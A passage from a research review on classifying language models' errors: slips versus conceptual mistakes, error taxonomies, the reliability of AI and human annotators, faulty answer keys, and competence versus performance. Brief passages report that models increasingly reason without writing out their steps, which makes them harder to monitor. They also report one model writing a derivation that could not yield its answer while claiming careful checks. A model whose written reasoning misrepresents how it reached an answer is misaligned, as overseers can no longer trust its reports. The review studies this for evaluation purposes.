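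There are good reasons not to take the slip probability literally. It was high on the questions that few models got right, with a correlation of −0.88, so it may mostly measure how hard a question is. According to van de Sande, Baker and colleagues ruled out slip probabilities of a half or more as nonsensical. Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated answers, with 30 skills and 1,000 questions. With slip and guess probabilities of 0.2, the method correctly recovered the whole set of skills for 98% of the simulated models. When they raised both probabilities to 0.3, that fell to 61%.

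If the table of skills omits one that a question requires, a conceptual error can also be miscounted as a slip. One question asks for the smallest distance between the origin and a parabola. For this question, the first version of the table listed only a skill involving the range of functions, and the revised version added solving equations. Under the first version, a language model that understood ranges but couldn't solve the equation would have had all the listed skills, so its error would have counted as a slip.

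In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoid the yes-or-no assumption by grading each language model from 0 to 1 on each of 100 skills. They analysed 3,811 models on 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. When they repeated the fitting from different random starting points, the grades on each skill correlated at 0.96 between runs. For a rival method with unnamed dimensions of ability, the correlation was about zero, and it reached only 0.10 to 0.43 after they rotated the results to match as closely as possible. Much as with Beck and Chang's parameters, very different accounts of ability fitted the same answers. The rival method was nevertheless slightly better at predicting answers to new questions.

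Fixing the list of skills and the questions that belong to each makes the grades reproducible, though not necessarily correct. Three annotators checked 780 skill-question pairings and accepted 84 per cent by majority vote. Grading knowledge also removes the division between knowing a skill and not knowing it, which the slip probability depended on. If a language model has a grade of 0.6 on a skill and gets a question wrong, *SkillEval* can estimate how likely the wrong answer was, but it has no separate probabilities for slipping and for not knowing.

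## Sorting the errors of language models into categories

One way to study a model's errors is to read its working and assign each fault to a category. This can show what went wrong in a particular answer, which a record of right and wrong answers can't. A set of such categories is called an error taxonomy.

Early taxonomies had few categories. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) recounts that in 2024 Li and colleagues had GPT-4 sort mathematical errors into nine types. Telling a large model which type of error it had made helped it correct the error. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same year the creators of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, reviewed GPT-4o's errors by hand and attributed 39 per cent to reasoning, 35 per cent to missing knowledge, 12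 per cent to calculation and 4 per cent to misunderstanding the question.

### Five taxonomies

In *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, Zhang and Graf (2025) gave four models ten problems of each of three kinds: multiplying two five-digit numbers, finding two numbers from their sum and product, and finding whole numbers that satisfy an equation such as 2x³ = 5y². Each model tried every problem three times. OpenAI's o1, one of the four models, then labelled each step as correct given the steps before it, a procedural error (a mistake in copying, arithmetic or algebra with no misunderstanding behind it), a conceptual error, or an impasse. Procedural errors were the most frequent. Conceptual errors appeared mainly in the whole-number equations.

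The choice of problems helps explain this result. When someone who knows long multiplication gets a five-digit product wrong, the error is almost always a slip, and GPT-4o got only two of its 30 products right.

Zhang and Graf also had pairs of agents discuss the problems. With GPT-4o, the pairs got 14 of 30 products right, up from 2, and 15 of 30 equations, up from 8. With DeepSeek-V3, they got all 30 equations right, up from 21. Discussion helped with the products, where procedural errors were common, and with the equations, where there were also conceptual errors. Zhang and Graf did not break the gains down by type of error, so it is unclear which type the discussion removed.

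Yoshida and colleagues sorted whole solutions by hand, using 583 problems from the MATH test that Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from December 2024, had got wrong. They defined 21 classes of error in five groups and assigned 634 labels, since some solutions belonged in more than one class. Logical errors received 230 labels, misunderstandings of the problem 185, and errors in arithmetic and algebra 135, which is 23.2 per cent of the number of problems. Only 32 labels were for faulty knowledge of mathematical concepts, such as misremembering a theorem.

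Ashury-Tahan and colleagues studied a much larger sample of about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets. An AI model described the first major error in each answer and then grouped its descriptions into 17 categories. The largest category, at 16 per cent, was leaving out something the question required.

In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) gave four models 427 short computer programs and asked what each program would output for a given input. When a model was wrong, they read its reasoning trace and judged why. In one case the model worked out 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9. In another it reached the correct output, "aaayyyaba", but reported it as "aaayyyaab".

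The most recent of the five, *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested 39 models on QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics. Claude Opus 5 then assigned each wrong answer to one of four categories.

| | What it sorts | Categories | Who labels | Category closest to slips, and its share |
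|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Graf | Steps | Procedural, conceptual, impasse | o1, with a human check of some steps | Procedural errors, the most frequent kind |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Solutions | 21 classes in five groups | The researchers | Arithmetic and algebra, 23% |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Answers, by first major error | 17 | An AI model | Computation, 8% overall and 22% on three reasoning tests |
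| Abdollahi and colleagues | Reasoning traces | Nine | The researchers | Computation, about 48% |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | Answers, by decisive cause | Conceptual, calculation, strong prior, instruction following | Claude Opus 5 | Calculation, 22% for stronger models and 19% for weaker ones |

The shares of slips in the last column range from 8 to 48 per cent, and much of the difference comes from the tasks. A model predicting the output of a computer program is given the method and mostly has to carry it out. By contrast, many of the 35 datasets behind the 8 per cent figure involve medical conversations, formatting rules or calls to software tools, and need little arithmetic. We can therefore infer very little about the share of slips on one kind of task from the share on another.

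### Errors that fall between the categories

The shares are also hard to compare because different taxonomies put the same error in different categories. One model in the data of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had to count the regions into which nine planes divide space. It used a formula that holds only when the planes are in general position, which these were not. Their taxonomy classifies this as a computation error. Yoshida and colleagues have a class for applying a theorem whose conditions are not met, and they put it under logic. In the terms used here, it is a conceptual error, because the model chose the wrong method.

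Logical errors cause the most trouble, since they were the largest group in Llama's solutions. *PhysMaster* (2025), which describes an AI system for physics research, divides errors into conceptual ones, which use the wrong physics, and analytical ones, which use the right physics but work it out incorrectly. It counts flaws of logic in a derivation as analytical. Counting all 230 of Llama's logical errors as analytical, along with its 135 errors in arithmetic and algebra, would put 58 per cent of the labels in that category. That share would be too high, because 77 of the 230 were theorems applied where they didn't hold, but it shows how much one decision about categories can change the result.

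Some errors that look conceptual are probably slips. Yoshida and colleagues describe a problem in which someone has at least 200 eggs and has one left over whether they pack them in twelves or in thirteens. Llama correctly worked out that 157 is the smallest number that leaves one over both ways, but gave it as the answer even though it is less than 200. The researchers class this as a misunderstanding of the problem. Yet when the instructions gave a list of five checks, including whether the model had extracted all the conditions, it applied the 200-egg minimum and correctly answered 313. This suggests that it had only overlooked the condition the first time.

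On 4,300 other problems from the same test, the list of checks reduced Llama's wrong answers by only 3 per cent, which suggests that most of its errors were not like this one. The list reduced wrong answers by 36 per cent for another model, Qwen3-32B.

QFT-Bench has a similar case among its examples of conceptual errors. The problem involves diagrams in which lines representing particles meet at points. A line inside the diagram has two ends, so it counts twice when one adds up the lines at all the points. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly counted one particle's internal lines twice, and in the same row of working counted the other particle's only once. Liu, Li and colleagues call this applying the wrong physics. But the model applied the right rule to the first particle, which suggests that it dropped a factor of two for the second.

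Their category of "strong-prior" errors, in which a familiar result displaces the one the question calls for, is harder still to place. In one case, Kimi-K3 derived the correct expression for a quantity called a charge, but then got the answer wrong by multiplying it by a constant to match the usual textbook form. This closely resembles Norman's capture errors, with the textbook form as the habit. It is reasonable to call the error a slip, since the model had already written down the right answer. In other cases, a model uses a textbook convention from the start even though the question specifies a different one, and one can't tell whether it understood the instruction.

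Even errors in calculation can come from missing knowledge. Abdollahi and colleagues include in their computation category a model that added minus infinity to infinity and got 0, where Python returns "not a number". The error may have been a slip, or the model may never have learned the rule.

Other taxonomies don't separate slips from misunderstandings. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests AI agents on whole research projects, has a category called "get the physics wrong" that covers both subtle mistakes in formulas and a lack of the relevant knowledge. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) sorts errors in proofs by their consequences. A fatal error invalidates the whole argument, and a recoverable one needs only a minor repair. This helps readers decide whether to rely on a proof, but it doesn't identify the kind of error, because a single wrong sign can be fatal and a small misunderstanding can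 be recoverable.

When an answer contains several errors, its label depends on a rule for choosing between them. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research, ranks conceptual errors first, so an answer with both a wrong assumption and a wrong sign counts as conceptual, whereas QFT-Bench ranks conceptual errors last. Despite its rule, *PHYRD* found more calculation errors than conceptual ones. When models had to reproduce research results, their 211 wrong answers included 84 calculation errors and 70 conceptual errors.

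### Whether the mix changes as models improve

QFT-Bench shows most clearly how errors differ between weaker and stronger models, because it applies the same problems and categories to models that scored from 41 to 100 per cent. The first two columns below give the shares that Liu, Li and colleagues report for the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves of the models. The last two are estimates based on those shares and the models' scores.

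| | Share of errors, stronger half | Share of errors, weaker half | Errors per model, stronger half | Errors per model, weaker half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23% | 47% | 0.9 | 11.5 |
| Calculation | 22% | 19% | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Strong prior | 23% | 13% | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Instruction following | 32% | 21% | 1.2 | 5.1 |

The stronger models made fewer errors of every kind. They made about a thirteenth as many conceptual errors as the weaker models and between a fifth and a sixth as many calculation errors, so calculation errors made up a slightly larger share of the total. Careless errors followed the same pattern between Clements's low and average achievers.

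If strong-prior errors count as slips, slips made up 45 per cent of the errors in the stronger half of the models and 32 per cent in the weaker half. The largest category for the stronger models has little to do with physics. It includes answers to a different question from the one asked, and right answers marked wrong because the model didn't put them in a box as instructed. The stronger half gave about 75 wrong answers in total, so relabelling a few would noticeably change its percentages.

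The figures in *PHYRD* partly agree. GPT-5.6 Sol made the fewest errors of the five models, and without tools it also had the smallest share of conceptual errors, with 2 out of 21 on questions that went beyond published results. With tools, its calculation errors on these questions fell from nine to two, but its conceptual errors rose from two to four. These numbers are tiny, but the shift toward conceptual errors makes sense. Software can take over a calculation more easily than the choice of what to calculate, so a model with good tools may make few errors, but a large share of them may be conceptual.

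Formal proofs make it easier to separate planning from execution cleanly, because a program can check every step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models released since late 2024. Their proof checker tolerates trivial departures from the required notation, which an ordinary checker would reject, and looks for the first substantive error. They found that leading models often had a surprisingly strong proof strategy even when they carried it out badly.

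They also found that models often wrote a logically invalid step but rejected the same step when shown it alone. A taxonomy would classify that step as faulty logic, but by the test of knowledge it was a slip, since the model could identify the inference as invalid. If many logical errors are of this kind, taxonomies that treat logic as a separate category undercount slips, perhaps by a lot.

### Checking the labels

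All of this depends on the labels being right. Even human experts struggle to apply them consistently, and AI annotators have a further problem, which Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) found in *Agreement Is Not Validity*. They had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 classify pupils' errors in 100 extracts from recorded conversations between pupils and mathematics tutors. Two researchers, working separately, classified the same extracts with the same written guide, then settled their 29 disagreements by discussion. The options included "conceptual gap", "procedural slip", and a label for extracts with too little information to judge.

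Cohn and colleagues measured agreement with the kappa statistic, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the final human labels. The two researchers had scored 0.59 with each other before their discussion, so a model matched the human labels about as well as one researcher matched the other. But the models tended to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them was no improvement, scoring 0.57.

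All three models diagnosed conceptual gaps too often. This was their most common wrong label for every other category. They applied it to 61 per cent of the procedural slips and correctly identified only 22 per cent. They also applied it in 35 per cent of their judgements on extracts that the researchers considered impossible to diagnose. All three diagnosed a conceptual gap in one such extract, where the pupil said correctly that 6 divided by 2 is 3, began the next step, and became inaudible.

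Only six of the 100 extracts were procedural slips, so the 61 per cent represents 11 judgements out of 18. The guide may also have contributed, because it told annotators to go through the categories in order and take the first that fitted, and "conceptual gap" came before "procedural slip". But the researchers followed the same order and did not show the same tendency.

Claude Opus 5 also assigned the error categories in QFT-Bench. If it had the same tendency with physics, the true share of conceptual errors in both halves would be lower than the table gives. The tendency could not easily explain the difference between the halves unless it was stronger for weak models. It may also be weaker in physics, because a complete written derivation is better evidence than a child's interrupted sentence. Liu, Li and colleagues had three physicists check 60 of the answers, and the physicists agreed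 with Opus 5 in 98 per cent of cases on whether the answer was right. Liu, Li and colleagues report no such check of the error categories.

The checks that other researchers did carry out are mostly lenient. An expert who checked 70 steps from Zhang and Graf's multiplication problems agreed well with o1's labels (kappa 0.74), but had seen those labels before judging. With GPT-4o as the annotator, kappa was only 0.37. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues asked a second AI model to choose between the assigned category and another picked at random, and it chose the assigned one 92 per cent of the time. That test would catch an absurd label but would rarely catch a slip filed as a conceptual error, because the alternative was usually something quite different, such as a formatting error. Two AI models can also agree on a wrong diagnosis, as Cohn and colleagues found.

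A more demanding test is to repair the fault named by the label and check whether the model then reaches the right answer. Abdollahi and colleagues did this for 439 computation errors. They ran the miscalculated expression in Python, gave the model the correct result along with the sound part of its earlier reasoning, and asked it to continue. The model then reached the right output in 258 cases. In the other 181 it ignored the corrected value, went wrong later in a loop or a branch of the program, or made a new mistake. The label had identified a real fault in those cases, but something else also kept the model from the right answer. The 258 successes do not all confirm the label either, because some scattered errors would have disappeared if the model had simply tried again, and Abdollahi and colleagues report no such comparison.

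### When the answer key is wrong

Sorting errors by cause requires first knowing which answers are wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research calculations in theoretical physics whose solutions were unpublished. GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem on the benchmark's "realistic" track. Several more of its answers seemed wrong at first because they differed from the experts' solutions. When the experts rechecked their own work, they found subtle errors, and in every such case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

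Faulty answer keys are an old problem. Fifteen of the labels Yoshida and colleagues gave to Llama's work were for answers that were right, or for mistakes in the dataset. Such faults matter more as models improve. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has ten wrong answers in its key. A model that truly gets 700 right will have about 307 answers marked wrong, only seven of them because of errors in the key. A model that truly gets 990 right will have about 20 marked wrong, and half of those will be correct.

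Anyone who sorted the stronger model's 20 errors into categories would invent causes for ten of them. They would probably choose conceptual causes, since the working would be tidy and the answer would seem to follow from a different view of the problem. Asking the question again wouldn't help, because a model that can solve the problem will keep giving the right answer, and so will appear to repeat an error.

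Automatic marking also introduces mistakes. *FrontierPhysics* includes a category called "false grading" among the failures of GPT-6 Astra, for work that an AI reviewer marked differently from human researchers. In one example, the agent had done the right thing, but the reviewer had not followed its own instructions properly.

### What a reasoning trace leaves out

The text may not show the cause of an error, even when the answer key is correct and the annotator is careful. Zhang and Graf found some wrong answers in which no step was clearly wrong. A reasoning trace also may not show the computation that produced the answer. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

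Correct answers provide some evidence of how often a model's answer doesn't follow from its written steps. Liu, Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check this for each correct answer on QFT-Bench. Averaged over the 39 models, 7.2 per cent of correct answers did not follow from the steps. The rate was between 20 and 40 per cent for the Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. These figures are rough, because the physicists who checked a sample agreed with Opus 5 only 73 per cent of the time.

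In one easily verified example, a problem asked for a quantity that depends on a parameter λ. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a line of working that equals 2 for every λ, then gave the correct formula, adding that it had tracked the signs carefully and that many references confirmed the result. The formula can't have come from that line, and the model had most likely memorised it. A wrong answer can arise in the same way, when a model misremembers a formula and writes a derivation to fit it. An annotator who found a lost sign in that derivation would record a slip, although correcting the sign would not have changed the answer.

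## Testing whether a model understands what it got wrong

When a model's working doesn't show why it went wrong, a tester can ask follow-up questions, as Newman's interviewers did with pupils. The tester might ask the model to explain the concept, solve the problem with different numbers, or try again with a missing fact supplied. These tests assume that a model can have an ability and still fail to show it. Philosophers and psychologists debated the same assumption about people long before language models existed.

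### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for the speaker's actual use of it. People lose track of long sentences, get distracted and change their minds halfway through, so what they say is an imperfect guide to the grammar they know. In these terms, a slip is a failure of performance by someone who has the competence.

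The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen applied the idea to reasoning in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). Psychologists had found that most people fail some simple-looking problems in logic and probability. In one, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people have to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose the A and the 4, but the right choice is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. Cohen argued that no such experiment can show that people's competence is faulty, because the standards of good reasoning rest on people's intuitions. He concluded that the errors must have another source, such as a lapse in performance or a misleading problem.

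Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested part of this claim in *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000). University students who did badly on one kind of reasoning problem tended to do badly on others, and those with higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, did better on most of them. Momentary lapses can't explain this pattern, because they should occur more or less at random, leaving people who failed one problem no more likely than others to fail a different one.

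However, scores could correlate across problems because some people are careless with every kind of problem, even if they have all the necessary knowledge. Clements's low achievers made about one and a half times as many careless errors per pupil as the average achievers. Stanovich and West treated limited capacity for mental computation as a separate explanation from lapses, and the link with SAT scores fits that explanation too.

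Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, looked for a pattern in language models' errors. They took 4,118 mathematics questions from Chinese-language software that had recorded pupils' answers, and worked out which questions were prerequisites for others, as addition is for multiplication. Pupils answered 80 per cent of all the questions correctly, but 94 per cent of the prerequisites of questions they got right. The best of the eight models, Qwen3-80B, scored 92.5 per cent overall and 93.9 per cent on the prerequisites of questions it got right. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 84.0 and 84.9 per cent. So knowing that a model had answered an advanced question correctly barely helped predict whether it would get the simpler ones right.

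Cui and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is fragmented and that their right answers may come from matching patterns, but random slips would produce much the same figures. A model that understood everything but slipped at random on 7.5 per cent of questions would score 92.5 per cent both overall and on the prerequisites. Repeating the questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

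Cui and colleagues also report that pupils had every prerequisite right for 72.7 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 48.2 per cent for Qwen3-80B. This comparison may overstate the pupils' advantage because they attempted only some of the questions, and it is easier to get every prerequisite right when there are fewer of them.

### Whether the distinction suits AI models

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect the distinction between performance and competence, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines the distinction without referring to a mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal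 conditions.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers apply the distinction in only one direction. When a model succeeds, researchers ask whether it has the ability, but when it fails, they assume that it doesn't. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test items. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

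The main difficulty with the definition is the phrase "ideal conditions". A model's defender can excuse any failure by imagining better conditions, and then nothing could count as evidence that the ability is missing. To limit these excuses, Millière and Rathkopf propose that a failure doesn't count against competence if its cause lies outside the parts of the system that produce its successes. The rule is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing which parts those are. Psychologists can at least measure a person's memory and attention separately from their grammar.

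*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether it is fair to discount people's errors as mere performance while holding every error against a model. Researchers could make the same allowance for models, or they could accept that human competence may be less perfect than linguists suppose and count people's errors too. Either way, they need some independent evidence that a model has the relevant ability before calling its error a slip.

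### Explaining a concept and then using it

One source of such evidence is the model's own explanation. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Their premise is that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

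Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and they write the correct interpretation as f*. A keystone is the smallest set of questions S that rules out every human misunderstanding, so any interpretation a person might hold that agrees with f* on all of S must be f* itself. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after villages with fake façades, if it answers everything in S correctly but its interpretation differs from f* somewhere else.

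One study used a correct definition as the first test of whether a model understood a concept. Seven models each defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory, and 11 psychological biases. Of the 224 definitions, 94.2 per cent were correct. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly. It classified examples, generated new ones that met extra conditions, and edited passages so that they became examples or stopped being examples.

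| Wrong after a correct definition | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues double the classification failure rates so that random yes-or-no answers would score 1, and they report the overall rate as 0.55. The table gives the percentages before doubling. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves the rates for generating and editing as well, but those were never doubled. For example, Gemini failed all nine of its generating tasks in game theory, a rate of 100%, which halving would reduce to 50%.

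The post's other objections are better. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition is unreliable evidence of understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to a similar worry by requiring correct classifications as well, but the models' later answers were only modestly better. They did not give the tasks to people, so the human failure rate is unknown. The post's writer suspects that it would be below 20 to 30 per cent.

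Some of the tasks also required more than understanding the concept. In game theory, a model might have to construct a table of payoffs in which every number was different and one player's best strategy had an exact probability. A model could understand the concept and still get the arithmetic wrong. On average, the seven models failed about 71 per cent of the generating tasks in game theory but only 16 per cent of those on psychological biases. They did much worse at classifying biases, getting about 35 per cent wrong, perhaps because the examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Claude failed none of its generating tasks on biases but disagreed with the experts on about 31 per cent of the posts.

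The definition of potemkin understanding also doesn't allow for slips. It treats a model's interpretation as a fixed function, so a single wrong answer after a correct definition proves that the interpretation is wrong. In the leading example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then recognises that it doesn't. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers. But people who call the white of an egg the yolk still know what a yolk is. GPT-4o's error looks more like a slip than a misunderstanding, because the model could explain the rule and recognise that it had broken it.

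Another of their experiments tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept. Nine models wrote five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then judged their own work in a separate conversation. They contradicted themselves 11 per cent of the time, from under 2 per cent for o3-mini to 32 per cent for GPT-4o. In a related experiment, models wrote new questions on concepts from a standard test, answered them, and graded both their answers and deliberately spoiled versions. The grades differed from those expected 31 per cent of the time. A consistent misconception would not produce such contradictions. Mancoridis and colleagues attribute them to conflicting ideas of the same concept, but a slip in writing or judging would also cause a contradiction.

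*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) is the closest to a rerun of the 2025 experiment on newer models. It covers ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all three of which now have successors. The models again judged their own output, this time on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.89 on their own valid examples and 0.67 on their own invalid ones. The average, 0.78, is the same as in the 2025 experiment when both are put on that scale. GPT-5.2 alone scored 0.86 and 0.69. The two experiments used different concepts and instructions, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a large improvement.

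A model's agreement with itself is a poor measure of understanding. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models were also more likely to repeat mistakes that physicians had confirmed in a set of clinical cases. The association held between the ten models but not between concepts within a model, and it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. The two could still go together, because a model that has the same wrong idea when it writes and when it judges will always approve its own work, as will a model that approves everything.

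### Changing the numbers or the wording

A model that memorised a solution may fail when the numbers change, while one that knows the method should still choose the right steps. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) turned 250 school word problems into templates and generated 2,000 versions of each, half with numbers up to 99 and half with numbers up to 9,999. It tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on every version.

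To sort the errors, another AI model replaced the numbers in each wrong solution with letters. Suppose the problem is to find the cost of 4 pens at $3 each. If a solution contains 4 × 3 = 13, the version with letters is X × Y, which matches the correct formula, so the error is a calculation error. If it contains 4 + 3 = 7, the formula becomes X + Y, which is wrong, so the error is a reasoning error. A solution with both faults counts as a reasoning error.

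| Share of all solutions, average of six models | Original problems | Numbers up to 99 | Numbers up to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation errors | 3.3% | 17.9% | 44.8% |
| Reasoning errors | 9.9% | 14.1% | 19.2% |
| All errors | 13.2% | 32.0% | 64.0% |

Most of the increase came from calculation errors, as one would expect from models doing arithmetic without a calculator. The rise in reasoning errors is more surprising, because the correct method is the same in all three columns. The original problems came from a public training set, so memorised solutions could explain part of the rise from the first column to the second. They can't explain the rise from the second to the third, because the problems were equally unfamiliar with either set of new numbers. A model that chooses the right steps for small numbers and the wrong ones for large numbers presumably knows the method but fails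 to use it, so some of these "reasoning errors" may be slips.

But the rise may be smaller than it looks. Yang and colleagues found that replacing numbers with letters worked about 90 per cent of the time. When it fails, a calculation error can be mislabelled as a reasoning error, and there were far more calculation errors with the larger numbers. If one in ten of these errors were mislabelled, that would account for about three of the five percentage points between the last two columns.

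A change to a problem can also make it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over analogies between strings of letters, such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to ?". Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at these. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and found that the models did worse, which they took as evidence that the models had no general grasp of analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly without the help of software. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet. Researchers would have to test counting separately to settle such a dispute.

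### Supplying a fact or a rule

A tester can also give the model the piece it seems to lack. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed tin of biscuits that have gone mouldy. A model may correctly identify that the shopper is unaware of the mould but still predict that the shopper will complain instead of paying. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) studied questions of this kind with three small models. Llama-3.1-8B identified what the characters knew 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. Guessing between the two options would have scored about 50 per cent, so something was steering the model towards the wrong answer.

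Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its score to 63.2 per cent. Since the model could already identify that state of mind, many of its errors look like failures to use what it knew. But the reminder also showed it which fact mattered, and a model that can't work that out unaided may be missing part of the understanding. Saxena and colleagues warn that a model may recover without having had all the knowledge it needed, or may keep failing despite having the capacity. Help can also make some answers worse. When they showed Llama related questions with answers, its score for predicting behaviour rose to 66.0 per cent, but its score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent.

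The result is clearer when a model lacks a whole rule. In *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), models had to infer the rule behind a visual concept from one example and a few counterexamples. Even with accurate written descriptions in place of the pictures, ten of the 16 models scored only 46 to 69 per cent. When given the rule, 15 of the 16 applied it correctly at least 98 per cent of the time, so most of their errors came from failing to find the rule rather than from misapplying it.

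### A second look, and a look inside

Asking a model to reconsider takes less work than writing new questions. In one case from *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), a model was asked what a character called Jake would believe was in a container he had labelled himself. It gave a wrong answer and justified it. When asked for its reasons, it went back over the story, identified Jake as the writer of the label, and corrected its answer. It therefore had everything it needed to answer correctly the first time.

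Such corrections are weaker evidence when the question has only two possible answers, because a model that changes its answer whenever it is challenged will correct all its errors. The tester should challenge some right answers too. If the model abandons those just as readily, its corrections are little evidence of what it knows.

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look there for the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. The simplest method uses the probabilities the model assigns to different texts. Millière and Rathkopf report that Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing whether models can distinguish a grammatical sentence, such as "every child has studied", from an ungrammatical one, such as "every child have studied". They asked the models which sentence was better and checked which one the models gave the higher probability. The probabilities often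 gave better results, which suggests that some models had learned the grammar but failed at answering questions about it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating these probabilities as a model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance.

The proposal works well for grammar, where the sentence is all there is to judge. It works less well for long calculations, because a model may give the right result a low probability until it has written out the working. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of Huginn, an experimental model that can process a text for more or fewer internal steps before it responds. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ____ were too big". After a few steps it preferred "jars", but after more it preferred "glow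 sticks". Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who can't solve a problem in their head but can with pen and paper.

Small networks provide the most direct evidence that a model can have a method and fail to use it. Nanda and colleagues trained one to do addition that wraps round, as on a clock face, and worked out how it did so. At one stage of training, the network had formed a general method for adding any two numbers, but it still did badly on new sums because the answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its score improved only after further training removed the memorised answers. Errors in that middle stage closely fit the definition of a slip. A tester who saw only its answers to new sums would have concluded that the network couldn't add. Such a method is much harder to find in a large language model, which does many things at once.

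### Guessing

A model that doesn't know an answer can still guess. A wrong guess is not a slip, because the model lacked the knowledge, and it doesn't have to come from a misconception either. Clements's pupil John was guessing in this way when he put his fractions in order. The guess probability in knowledge tracing covers only correct guesses, so measuring wrong ones requires a test that lets the model decline to answer.

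The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs such a test, called AA-Omniscience. It takes all the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Models that answer more questions correctly don't necessarily guess less. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 54 per cent of the questions in this test correctly and had a guessing rate of 88 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43 per cent correctly and had a guessing rate of 58 per cent. The article describes the rate as a share of all answers, but Gemini can't have guessed wrongly on 88 per cent of the questions if it got 54 per cent right. Taken as a share of the questions each model didn't answer correctly, the rates mean that about 40 per cent of Gemini's responses overall were wrong, compared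 with about 33 per cent of Claude's.

The rate also depends on the questions and instructions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) used the same calculation on questions about obscure facts and found an average of only 11 per cent for Claude models. GPT-4.1 almost never declined to answer, and its rate was 98 per cent or more. Small versions of GPT-5 had rates of 3 to 4 per cent.

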